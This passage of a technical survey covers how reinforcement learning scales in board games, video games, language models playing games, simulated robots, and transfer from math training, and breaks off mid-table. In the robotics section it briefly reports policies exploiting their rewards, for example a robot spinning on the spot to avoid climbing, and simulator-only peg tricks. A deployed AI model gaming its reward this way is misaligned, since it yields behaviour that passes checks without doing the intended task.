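A game's rules determine its score, whereas a coding task needs a person to write its tests. A program can apply those rules to run millions of games without human players, and each game ends in a clear result. A video game is already software, so an agent trains on the same task it will face later, while a robot trained in simulation has to cope with differences between the simulator and the real world. These advantages made games the first field in which RL improved steadily with compute.

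Two-player games also allow self-play, in which a program plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does. Its chance of winning therefore stays near 50%, where a win-or-loss result gives the most information.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). Its neural network starts with random parameters. For any position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

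Before each move in training, AlphaZero simulates 800 possible continuations. It favours moves that the network considers likely, that lead to good positions, and that earlier simulations rarely tried. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which is usually better than the network's own because it reflects what happens next. AlphaZero chooses its move using π, and the game continues to its actual result, *z*. Training then minimises

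$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pushes the estimated result towards the actual result. The second pushes the network's probabilities towards those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters θ small. The improved network then guides a stronger search, which gives the network better moves to copy.

The search lets AlphaZero learn much more from each game than it could from the win or loss alone. If the network gives a move a 10% probability but 480 of the 800 simulations begin with it, training pushes the probability towards 60%, whoever wins the game. GRPO has no such target for each step.

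In chess, AlphaZero played 44 million training games in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. It overtook Stockfish, a world-champion chess program, after four hours. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games and drew the rest. DeepMind used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go but trained a separate network for each, so each network could play only its own game.

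Shen and colleagues point out that a language model has too many possible outputs to find rewards by chance, so it can't start from random behavior. In chess, random players can finish a game because AlphaZero's program removes illegal moves, and any game that isn't drawn has a winner to learn from.

### Training and search in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how AlphaZero's method scales in Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Jones chose Hex because changing the board size changes the difficulty. He trained about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then had saved versions play one another to calculate their Elo ratings. The training took only about 500 GPU-hours.

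On every board, the best rating rose by about 500 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, until it reached perfect play. A rating lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A player with ten times its opponent's training compute should therefore win about 95% of games, and one with twice the compute about 70%, which Jones rounds to two thirds. He compares this with a toy model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. In that model, a player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins exactly two thirds of the time. A tenfold increase in compute is worth 400 Elo points in the toy model, slightly fewer than in Hex.

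Each run followed an S-curve and levelled off. The straight line appeared only when Jones took the best result at each level of compute, because larger networks kept improving after smaller ones stopped. Jones's results are a public example of the pattern that could explain OpenAI's straight line from o1 to o3. They also show that Elo ratings can have a ceiling, since no player can improve on perfect play.

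Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones could predict results on larger boards from results on small ones, and his predictions improved quickly as he included more board sizes. He could therefore forecast how much compute a harder task would need, as well as the result of a longer run. Mathematics problems have no equivalent of board size, so this kind of forecast is much harder for language models.

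Jones also varied how much the trained players searched before each move. Ten times more training compute replaced about 15 times more search. At that rate, 100 times more training compute would replace about 225 times more search. Ord used 1,000 instead of 225 when he estimated how much more RL compute would match a new generation of GPT. With 225, his estimate falls from a million times more RL compute to about 50,000 times more.

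A bigger problem with using Hex for that estimate is that Ord applied the exchange rate to pretraining, but all of the training in Hex was RL. Jones's result therefore compares RL directly with inference, and the slope for RL is about 1.2 times as steep. In OpenAI's o1 charts, the slope for RL was only half as steep as for inference. Tree search differs from written reasoning, and Jones could use larger networks as compute grew, so the Hex rate may not apply to language models. But it is good evidence that RL does not always scale worse than inference.

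*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar scaling in the board games Connect Four and Pentago. Neumann and Gros, who found that scaling, calculated in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) that AlphaZero might have played better for the same training compute with a network up to 100 times larger. This assumes that their law holds for much bigger games such as chess and Go, which they did not test. If it does, AlphaZero's training curve flattened at the end partly because its network was too small.

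### Why the average score misleads

Researchers usually report an agent's average score in a single-player video game, but that score can jump even when skill improves steadily. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) uses StarPilot as an example, a shooting game that gives one point for each enemy destroyed and a bonus of ten for finishing the level. An agent needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but only a little more to average 15 or 20.

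Their replacement, intrinsic performance, is the least compute that any model in a family needs to reach a given average score. Suppose the most economical run that averages 15 points takes 10¹⁵ operations. Every agent that averages 15 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵, however much compute its own training used. Hilton and colleagues found that this quantity, *I*, fits a law much like those for pretraining:

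$$\frac{1}{I^{\,b}} = \frac{k_1}{N^{\,m}} + \frac{k_2}{E^{\,n}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *E* is the number of steps the agent has played, and the other symbols are fitted constants. More parameters shrink the first term, and more play shrinks the second.

A developer can use the law to decide how to divide compute between a larger network and more practice, but not to forecast a score that no model has yet reached, because the best intrinsic performance equals the compute used by definition. In StarPilot and two similar games, the best model size grew as compute to a power between about 0.40 and 0.65. In a one-against-one version of the team game Dota 2, the power was about 0.76, compared with about 0.5 for language models. Hilton and colleagues consider these figures uncertain, partly because they did not run a separate learning-rate schedule for each compute budget, and suggest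 that careful measurements might give 0.5 everywhere.

Hilton and colleagues also found that an ordinary measure, the ratio of failures to successes, scales smoothly in CoinRun, where the agent either collects a coin or fails. The ratio fell by about 60% for each tenfold increase in compute on the easy setting and 67% on the hard one. When failures are rare, the failure rate falls by nearly the same percentage. Tan and colleagues found only a 23% reduction for their largest model in mathematics, but they kept the model's size fixed, while Hilton and colleagues let it grow.

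### A forecast tested at 100 times the compute

An Elo rating can forecast performance that no agent has reached, as Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed in October 2026. They trained agents from scratch on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game in which an agent explores, fights enemies and descends through a dungeon. They compared every pair of agents on 1,024 reserved levels. The researchers fitted power laws for the best settings and a straight line for the rating. These imply the following changes for each tenfold increase in training compute:

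| Quantity | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Model size, in operations per frame | ×2.8 | ×2.7 |
| Frames of play | ×3.6 | ×3.7 |
| Batch size | ×2.5 | ×1.8 |
| Learning rate | ×0.95 | ×0.83 |
| Elo rating | +241 points | +224 points |

The exponents for model size are 0.44 and 0.43, so model size and the amount of play grow at fairly similar rates, much like model size and the amount of text under the Chinchilla rule. With a gain of 241 points, the new agent would beat the old one on about 80% of levels.

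Zheng and colleagues first fitted the laws for batch size and learning rate to runs of up to 10¹⁶ operations and tested them at 10¹⁷. The predicted settings produced average scores within about 2% of the best scores they found. They then used runs of up to 10¹⁷ operations to predict the best model size at 10¹⁸. The prediction was 3% too high in Craftax and 31% too high in StarPilot, but even the larger error lowered the rating by only about 8 points. The predicted ratings were within 45 points of the best results.

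At 10¹⁹ operations, 100 times the largest budget in the fit, both predictions were about 80 points too high. That is an error of about 11 percentage points in the win rate, which is good for such a long extrapolation. But the last tenfold increase in compute improved agents less than the fitted line predicts. Agents of the recommended sizes gained about 210 points in StarPilot and only about 123 in Craftax. The Craftax curve may be starting to flatten, though one budget is too little evidence to be sure.

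The largest run still reached 54.0% on the Craftax benchmark after 135 billion frames of play. The previous record was 20.6%, set with 4 billion frames.

Small experiments in Craftax can also mislead. A larger model did better than a smaller one at 10¹⁴ operations, worse at 3×10¹⁴, and better again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because agents first learned to fight, then stopped fighting as they learned to enter the dungeon, which brought more reward. On their account, this switch needed little extra capacity, so the smaller model benefited from having seen more frames. They doubt that one scaling law can cover every RL environment.

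### The cost of learning Dota 2 from nothing

OpenAI Five shows how much compute a complex game can take without pretraining. In Dota 2, two teams of five fight for about 45 minutes, and the agent makes about 20,000 decisions per game. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that training took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days, or about 6.7×10²² operations. That is roughly a ninth of Chinchilla's compute, though OpenAI Five had only 159 million parameters to Chinchilla's 70 billion.

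OpenAI Five played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older ones. A win or loss at the end was not enough to guide so many decisions, so the reward also included points for events such as collecting resources. In April 2019, it beat the world champions 2–0 in a version of Dota 2 limited to 17 of the game's 117 characters. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, counting those abandoned by human players as wins, or 99.0% excluding them.

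OpenAI changed the game settings, the network and the training method throughout the project, and adapted the existing agent more than 20 times instead of restarting training. It then trained a new agent from scratch with the final set-up. The new agent used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute, about a fifth as much as the original, and won over 98% of games against it. The new agent was still improving when training stopped. The better set-up therefore mattered far more than the fivefold difference in compute.

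Even then, RL needed far more practice than a person does. For the one-against-one version, Hilton and colleagues roughly estimated that a human would need 50 to 500 hours to match an agent trained for 5 billion steps, which is 100 to 1,000 times less play than the agent needed. They expected pretrained models to narrow this gap because these models would start a new game with relevant knowledge, as people do.

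### Language models that play games

Pretraining helps less if the model learned little about the game from it. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train three Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on chess puzzles. When only the correct move earned a reward, two of the three models learned nothing. A graded reward, based on another network's estimate of the chance of winning after each move, generally worked better. But all three models levelled off at 25–30% accuracy, while expert human players solve about 60–80%.

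The reward was probably not the main obstacle, because the network that supplied it could solve 95.4% of the puzzles. Training on 1,000 examples of o3's chess reasoning before RL did not raise the plateau. When Hwang and colleagues tested the models' basic knowledge, none could work out the position after one to five given moves. The versions tuned to follow instructions chose the better of two moves only 52–54% of the time, little better than guessing. Hwang and colleagues conclude that RL could not make up for the missing chess knowledge. Shen and colleagues' results support this, since their much smaller models, pretrained on human chess games, continued to improve during RL.

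*The Weight of Silence* (2026) found a similar plateau in another chess language model. RL reduced illegal moves and eliminated false claims of checkmate, but it did not make the model a strong player.

Simple games might teach reasoning useful elsewhere. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a very simple form of poker and a negotiation game. Self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics, from 34.0% to 44.5%, although the training included no mathematics problems. SFT on 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%.

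Models with more previous training gained much less. The average rose by 2.0 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and by 1.4 points for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Much of the base model's gain may therefore have come from learning to follow instructions and write out its reasoning. The game results also suggest this. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, self-play raised the base model's average win rate on six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but Qwen's instruction-tuned version won 57.6% without this training.

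Training against a fixed Gemini model raised a model's win rate against Gemini from 0% to 62.5%, but improved its benchmark scores less than self-play did. Liu and colleagues think the model learned to exploit its opponent's weaknesses, which self-play prevents because the opponent keeps changing.

The transfer to mathematics has not been easy to reproduce. SPIRAL reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6% on a set of problems from the 2023 AMC, a school mathematics contest. When Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's code on the same base model for *Stratagem*, the trained model scored 45% and the untrained model 50%. They argue that rewarding a model only for winning reinforces rules of thumb for one game as much as general methods, such as listing cases and calculating expected values. They had GPT-4 judge how general the reasoning was and reduced the reward for game-specific reasoning.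 The model then scored 60% on the AMC problems and 20% on the 2024 AIME, up from 10%, a gain of only three answers on a 30-problem exam.

Transfer between games is easier to test. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models on three games in which players have to work out one another's hidden roles. They tested the models against Gemma-3-27B on those games and on three similar ones that they had left out of training:

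| Model | Trained games, before RL | Trained games, after RL | New games, before RL | New games, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 48.9% | 80.8% | 32.5% | 36.7% |
| 4 billion | 56.7% | 81.1% | 39.7% | 54.4% |
| 32 billion | 61.4% | 82.2% | 48.3% | 55.6% |

All three models had already received SFT on winning games. RL brought them to nearly the same win rate on the games they trained on, but the smallest model improved little on new games.

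The 4-billion-parameter model's gain on new games was also unreliable. In a second run with the same recipe, its win rate on new games rose to 51.4% after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1% after 180, slightly below where it started. Its win rate on the trained games ended at 81.4%, so a developer tracking only those games would have missed the decline. Ten further runs with less training averaged 45.8% on new games.

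In experiments by He and colleagues, RL raised the Elo ratings of all three models by 39 to 80 points across 17 social games. Most of the improvement came from games with hidden roles, and two of the models also improved at bargaining. The models did not change significantly at bluffing games, although the hidden-role games they had trained on involve bluffing.

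## Robots trained in simulation

Developers usually train robots in a simulator first, because practice on real robots is slow and can damage them. *STRIDE* (2026) presents a faster way for humanoid robots to learn to walk, and tests it on one simulated robot with 83 minutes of practice, to imitate training on a single real machine. The method cut the average number of falls during training from over 2,000 to 440, which is still a lot for an expensive robot.

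### Thousands of robots on one processor

At each step of simulated practice, the policy takes the robot's joint angles and other measurements as input and outputs a movement, the simulator calculates what happens, and a reward function scores the result. Older simulators did the physics on ordinary processors while the neural network ran on a GPU, and copying data between the two could take 50 times as long as the GPU's own work. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used Nvidia's Isaac Gym, which avoids the copying by running the physics, the rewards and the learning on one GPU. A GPU can do the same calculation on thousands of sets of numbers at once, so it can simulate thousands of robots in parallel.

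Rudin and colleagues trained one policy to control about 4,000 simulated copies of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The robots practised on tiles of terrain with slopes, stairs and obstacles. A robot that crossed its tile moved to a harder one, and a robot that covered less than half the expected distance moved to an easier one. The policy learned to walk on flat ground in under 4 minutes and on rough terrain in under 20, while earlier projects had needed 12 to 120 hours for difficult terrain.

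If 4,000 robots each take 25 steps of 0.02 seconds between updates, every update uses 100,000 steps. A run of 1,500 updates then uses 150 million steps, or about 35 days of practice for a single robot. That is 600 times as much practice as *STRIDE* allows.

Adding robots helps only up to a point, because if the total number of steps per update is fixed, each robot contributes fewer consecutive steps. With fewer than about 25 steps per robot, or half a second, the policy had trouble learning which movements led to which results, and its performance dropped sharply.

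By late 2025, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues had trained a humanoid to walk on rough ground in 15 minutes on one RTX 4090 GPU (*Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, 2025). Humanoids have many joints to control, which makes them harder to train than simpler robots. Training was fast partly because it reused the same experience repeatedly, whereas PPO, the usual algorithm for this work, discards experience after each update.

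### Rewards for walking and for grasping

A walking reward compares the robot's velocity with the velocity it was told to reach. Zhu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiking in the Wild*, used this as one of the main terms for a humanoid:

$$r = 2\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v^* - v\rVert^2}{0.5^2}\right)$$

Here $v^*$ is the commanded velocity and $v$ is the actual one. A robot commanded to walk forward at 0.5 metres per second earns 2 points per step if it does so, 1.92 if it walks at 0.4, and 0.74 if it stands still. Because standing still earns points, another term subtracts half a point when the robot hardly moves. Further terms reward staying upright and penalise wasted energy, jerky movements and sliding feet.

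The policy can still exploit such a reward. When commands were chosen at random, the robot could learn to spin on the spot instead of climbing an obstacle. Zhu and colleagues therefore picked a reachable patch of flat ground and commanded the robot to walk towards it. With this change, the policy climbed a 40-centimetre platform in 100% of simulated attempts, compared with 12% without it.

*Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reward for six robot-arm tasks, including inserting a peg and screwing in a table leg. The arm earns 1 point when the object is in the right position and orientation. It also earns up to 0.1 each for bringing the object closer to the goal and for keeping the gripper near the object. It loses points for large or abrupt movements.

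An untrained arm would almost never screw in a table leg by chance, so it would rarely earn the full point. Yin and colleagues therefore started attempts from four kinds of position: with the gripper away from the object, close to it, holding it in the air, or with the object almost in place. The policy first learned to finish the task from close to the goal, then gradually from further away. This needed many simulated arms; with fewer, the policy made progress from starts close to the goal but didn't learn the whole task.

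### Why developers vary the simulation at random

No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so developers vary the physical properties of the simulated robots, a technique called domain randomisation. A policy trained on both slippery and rough floors cannot depend on one exact value for friction. If the real floor's friction falls within the training range, the policy should work on it.

Rudin and colleagues varied the friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25, added noise to the measurements, and pushed each robot every 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to one metre per second. Seo and colleagues also varied the robot's mass, the strength of its motor control and the delay before it acted. This variation makes the task harder to learn. When the pushes came every one to three seconds, PPO struggled, though the faster algorithms still learned to walk.

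Simulated camera images need similar treatment because they are cleaner than real ones. *StairMaster* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that climbs stairs with open gaps between the steps, using a depth camera to measure distances. In 30 real trials per staircase, the robot succeeded 93% of the time on a 37-degree staircase and 63% on a 55-degree one. Its success rate fell drastically when it was trained without simulated camera noise.

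### A humanoid on real stairs

Zhu and colleagues trained a policy on 4,096 simulated copies of the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, using one RTX 4090. They then trained some versions of it for another 40,000 rounds on particular tasks, such as stairs. A person steered the real robot by remote control, while the policy used a depth camera to place the robot's feet. The robot climbed stairs in all ten attempts, descended them in all ten and crossed a gap in eight of ten.

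These results depended on a penalty for stepping on edges. Zhu and colleagues placed invisible points inside each simulated foot and subtracted reward when a point came too close to an edge, with a larger penalty for a fast-moving foot. They also trained a policy without it:

| Terrain | Simulated success, no edge penalty | Real success, no edge penalty | Simulated success, with penalty | Real success, with penalty |
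|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs up | 100% | 8 of 10 | 100% | 10 of 10 |
| Stairs down | 99.8% | 6 of 10 | 99.95% | 10 of 10 |
| Deep gap | 99.9% | 3 of 10 | 100% | 8 of 10 |

There were only ten attempts per terrain, but the combined difference, 17 successes out of 30 against 28, is unlikely to be luck. The simulated figures come from a general walking policy, while the robot used a specialised one on real stairs, so the gap is the cleanest comparison between simulation and reality.

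In the simulator, stepping on an edge saves energy and rarely causes a fall, but on real terrain the foot may slip. The reward correctly scored the simulated robot, which crossed the gap almost every time, but the simulator did not accurately model what happens when a foot lands on an edge.

This problem does not arise in mathematics, because a proof that Lean accepts during training is still valid afterwards. A model that earns the reward more often has therefore become better at proving theorems. In the simulator, the policy trained without the penalty had almost no failures left to learn from, so more compute could have done little to improve its three successes out of ten on the real gap. Developers can raise this limit on real-world performance by correcting the simulator, varying it more widely or, as here, adding a penalty for behaviour that the simulator wrongly treats as safe.

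Developers often discover what to correct in the simulator only when a real robot fails. Seo and colleagues describe a cycle of training in simulation, testing on hardware, correcting the simulator and training again. Training in 15 minutes is valuable mainly because it lets developers repeat this cycle many times.

Simulated and real results can also agree closely. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% in both simulation and reality on six tasks, including sitting down, crawling and opening doors. The training data came from 1,000 computer-generated homes and took about 12,000 GPU-hours to produce. Success fell to 69% in simulation and 70% in reality when the robot had to complete two or three tasks in a row. These results show how well training on simulated data can transfer, but they do not measure how much RL contributed.

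### Why walking has gained more than handling objects

*Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) credits RL in simulation with revolutionising legged movement, but describes turning and moving an object within a robot's hand as still difficult. Most robots in use have simple two-finger grippers. Yin and colleagues used such a gripper, and even then their results in simulation were a poor guide to reality:

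| Task | Policy given exact positions, simulated | Camera policy, simulated | Camera policy, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| Screwing in a table leg | 94% | 44% | 56% |
| Inserting a drawer | 90% | 84% | 15% |

The initial RL training took 8 hours for the peg, 16 for the table leg and 24 for the drawer, on four L40S GPUs. Fine-tuning took another 8 to 24 hours. The simulator gave these policies the exact positions of the objects, which a real robot doesn't have. Yin and colleagues therefore recorded 80,000 simulated attempts and trained a second policy to imitate them from camera images. Much of the loss in performance on the peg and the table leg came from this step.

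The drawer policy scored highest of the three camera policies in simulation and lowest in reality. The robot has to flip the drawer before pushing it in, and small errors in controlling the arm were enough to make it fail. The peg and table leg policies did better in reality than in simulation, perhaps because the simulated tests included more difficult lighting and physics than the laboratory did.

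Contact between objects is hard to simulate precisely. One peg-insertion policy learned to turn the peg by pushing it against the back of the hole, and another learned to drop the peg and pick it up again. Both methods worked in the simulator but often failed on the real robot. Yin and colleagues therefore trained several policies and chose the one that coped best with random errors in its movements. Inserting a peg requires precise contact. Walking also depends on contact, but a foot usually lands on a fairly large surface, and the policy can learn to avoid awkward edges.

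Outside the simulator, many kinds of object handling are also harder to score than walking. A simulator can check the object's exact position, while a real arm needs cameras, other sensors or a person to judge the result. A walking robot's motion sensors can detect most falls.

Some developers skip simulation and run RL on a real arm. *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation via Centralized Training* (2026) reports that 160 minutes of training produced success rates of 80% at picking up and placing a tennis ball, 90% with a banana and 55% at resetting a pot. The average was 75%, compared with 40% for HIL-SERL, an earlier method, after the same training time. Training on a real arm avoids errors in simulated physics, but each robot can collect experience only in real time, and an expert still had to intervene during training.

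Pretraining can also reduce the amount of practice a robot needs. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot movements. If such a model can already complete a task occasionally, RL has successes to reinforce from the start, as it does with a base language model. But RL in simulation still requires a simulator that represents contact accurately, and practice on a real robot is still slow. Wilhelm and Kao had robot systems in mind when they studied how to divide a fixed RL budget, but they tested only language models on mathematics.

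### Predicting how much practice a robot needs

*Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) examines how extra computation can replace practice in value-based RL, which trains a network to predict the total future reward that would follow each possible action. The policy favours the actions with the highest predictions, and the network can learn from old experience as well as new.

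Rybkin and colleagues used 12 simulated tasks, mostly involving balancing, standing, walking and running. For each target score, they measured how the required number of steps of experience, $D$, changed with the number of updates per step, $\sigma$:

$$D(\sigma) = D_{\min}\left(1 + \left(\frac{\beta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha}\right)$$

More updates per step reduce the amount of experience needed, but never below $D_{\min}$. In the DeepMind Control tasks, $\beta$ is 0.45 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so going from one update per step to eight reduces the required experience by 28%. It also takes about 2.2 times as much compute, after accounting for the smaller batches that work best with more updates. In the OpenAI Gym tasks, the same change reduces the required experience by 55% and takes about 1.8 times as much compute. The extra compute might be worthwhile for a developer with a real robot but not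 for one with a fast simulator.

The fitted laws also predicted the best number of updates per step for budgets larger than those used in the fit. Adding updates alone can make performance worse, because the network overfits to old experience and becomes less able to learn from new experience. Rybkin and colleagues found that smaller batches and lower learning rates reduce these problems.

The predictions cover a fairly narrow range. The networks had fewer than 5 million parameters, their size stayed fixed within each group of tasks, and only one task used Isaac Gym. The law predicts the resources needed to reach a given score, but not the highest score achievable with more compute. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (2025) examines how to divide compute between more updates and a larger network. Zheng and colleagues later tested their forecasts in games at 100 times the compute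 used to make them.

### Networks with up to 1,024 layers

Networks for this kind of RL usually have two to five layers. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained much deeper ones to reach goals in simulation. Their method, contrastive RL, uses no separately written reward for progress. It trains a network to recognise which later situations belong to the same attempt as a given action, then trains the policy to choose actions likely to lead to the goal. Each attempt therefore provides many training examples, even if the robot never reaches its goal.

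They measured how many of 1,000 time steps the robot spent near the goal. These are six of their ten tasks:

| Task | Score, 4 layers | Score, 64 layers | Training time, 4 layers | Training time, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, no maze | 13 | 649 | 1.5 hours | 11.0 hours |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 | 8.7 hours | 46.7 hours |
| Four-legged robot, big maze | 61 | 441 | 2.1 hours | 11.7 hours |
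| Four-legged robot, hardest maze | 215 | 387 | 5.1 hours | 24.0 hours |
| Arm, easy pushing | 308 | 762 | 10.0 hours | 19.5 hours |
| Arm, hard bin-picking | 38 | 219 | 18.4 hours | 29.6 hours |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth instead of rising smoothly. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, while with 16 it walked upright. Extrapolating from the scores of shallow networks could not have predicted this. In the U-shaped maze, scores kept rising up to 1,024 layers, though the policy network had only 512 because training a deeper one was unstable. The 1,024-layer run took 134 hours, compared with 17 for 64 layers in the same timing test.

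Adding layers did not help every method. The standard value-based algorithms SAC and TD3 did not improve beyond four layers and sometimes got worse. When contrastive RL learned from a fixed set of recordings, going from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered its score on two of three tasks. Deeper networks did not improve simple imitation of expert recordings in a maze task either.

To find out why depth helped, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on experience collected by a third. Both learners did badly when the third network was shallow. When it was deep, it explored widely, and the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. Depth therefore helped networks both collect more varied experience and learn more from it.

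All ten tasks were simulated, and the results depended somewhat on the simulation software. The humanoid learned faster with one combination of physics-package versions than with another, but deeper networks did better with both.

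## Whether gains in mathematics carry over to other tasks

Training a language model by RL on mathematics may make it better or worse at other tasks, such as writing code, answering medical questions and following instructions. This matters to developers because mathematics problems are plentiful and easy to check, while many of the tasks that customers pay for are neither.

### An index of transfer

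Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 published reasoning models on three groups of benchmarks: mathematics, other reasoning (science, programming, planning and medicine), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following precise instructions. For each group *g*, they averaged the model's relative gain over its base model and divided it by the gain in mathematics:

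$$\Delta R_g = \text{mean}\left(\frac{R_{\text{model}} - R_{\text{base}}}{R_{\text{base}}}\right), \qquad \text{TI}_g = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_g}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

An index of 50 means the model's scores on that group of tasks improved half as much as its mathematics scores, in relative terms, and a negative index means they fell. Most models that did well in mathematics failed to carry the gain over to other tasks. Models trained by RL consistently had higher indices than those trained by SFT, and many of the SFT models got worse at the tasks that need little reasoning.

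Published models differ in much besides the training method, so Huan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B-Base in both ways on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. SFT imitated correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. RL used GRPO and only the final answers. These are the average scores, with four benchmarks in each group:

| Benchmarks | Base model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
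| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

The scores are more informative than the index, which is unstable when a base score or the gain in mathematics is small. A second SFT model, which imitated answers without long reasoning, improved so little in mathematics that its index for other reasoning was 741.5, even though it got worse on two of the four benchmarks. The RL model's index was 79.6, but it would be about 15 without ACPBench, a planning test on which the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%.

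Even the rise on ACPBench is doubtful. In a later study by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, the same base model scored 54.3% on that benchmark before RL on mathematics and 66.1% after. The two studies' scores after RL nearly agree, so the low starting score in the first study is probably due to how the base model was prompted or graded. The RL model's gains of 15 points on GPQA Diamond and 11 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, are better evidence of transfer.

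### Forgetting under imitation and under RL

A model forgets when training on one task makes it worse at others. To see why SFT causes more forgetting, Huan and colleagues compared each trained model's token probabilities with the base model's. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and is larger the more they differ. On instruction-following prompts, the divergence was 0.019 for the RL model and 0.283 for the SFT model trained without long reasoning.

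In the RL model's reply to a prompt asking for a resignation email, only 14 tokens ranked differently than they would have in the base model. An SFT model's reply had 158 such tokens, including many that someone might write when stuck on a math problem, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". SFT had taught the model to reason at length about a task that didn't need it.

RL changes the model less because the model learns from its own attempts. An update can make one of the model's existing ways of answering more common, but the model never has to copy text it would hardly ever write. Howard Chen and colleagues, whose work Cheng, Huang and colleagues cite, also say this is a major reason why models forget less with RL.

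Some of the apparent forgetting may not be lost knowledge. In HaluEval, a model must say yes or no to whether an answer contains invented information, so guessing should score about 50%. Huan and colleagues' SFT model with long reasoning scored 2.3%, which is too low for poor judgement alone to explain. Most of its responses probably did not give an answer in the required form, and the model may still have had the knowledge it needed.

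### Six subjects

Huan and colleagues trained only on mathematics. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Guru, a collection of 92,000 checkable problems in six subjects: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (predicting what a program will do without running it) and questions about tables. The researchers ran RL separately on 3,000 problems from each subject, starting from Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and tested every trained model on all six subjects.

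Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when their RL training was in another subject. They improved little at logic, simulation and tables unless they trained on them directly. The pattern was similar at both model sizes. Cheng, Hao and colleagues think the difference arises because pretraining includes a lot of mathematics, code and science. If so, RL in almost any subject can bring out abilities the base model already has, but a less familiar subject needs its own training.

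The explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure how much of each subject the pretraining data contained. Task difficulty could also produce some of the same pattern. Within mathematics, training on other subjects raised scores on easier tests much more than on AIME. The tasks with the lowest starting scores, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, hardly improved. A Qwen2.5 model can also improve at mathematics when trained with random rewards, so an improvement after training on logic puzzles doesn't show that the puzzles taught it any mathematics.

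Training on harder problems improved results in mathematics but sometimes worsened them on other tasks. After 200 steps on a set filtered for difficulty, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 21.7% on AIME, a mathematics contest, compared with 15.8% after training on the unfiltered set. On HumanEval, a test of simple programming, it scored 73.1% after training on the filtered set and 82.3% after training on the unfiltered one.

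Training on a mixture of all six subjects matched or beat training on any one of them, with little sign of interference between subjects. The mixed run had 18,000 problems, but only 3,000 from each subject, so also training on tables did not reduce a model's performance in mathematics. Training on the full Guru collection had its largest effect on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out who lives in which house. The Guru model scored 39% on these puzzles, while three published 7-billion-parameter models trained by RL mainly on mathematics or science scored at most 1%.

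### The same problems, two different models

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues, at Berkeley, took 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection and used GRPO to train two models on them, Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Each run took 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.6 million rollouts. They then tested the models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside mathematics. These are seven of the results:

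| Benchmark | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Gemma, before RL | Gemma, after RL |
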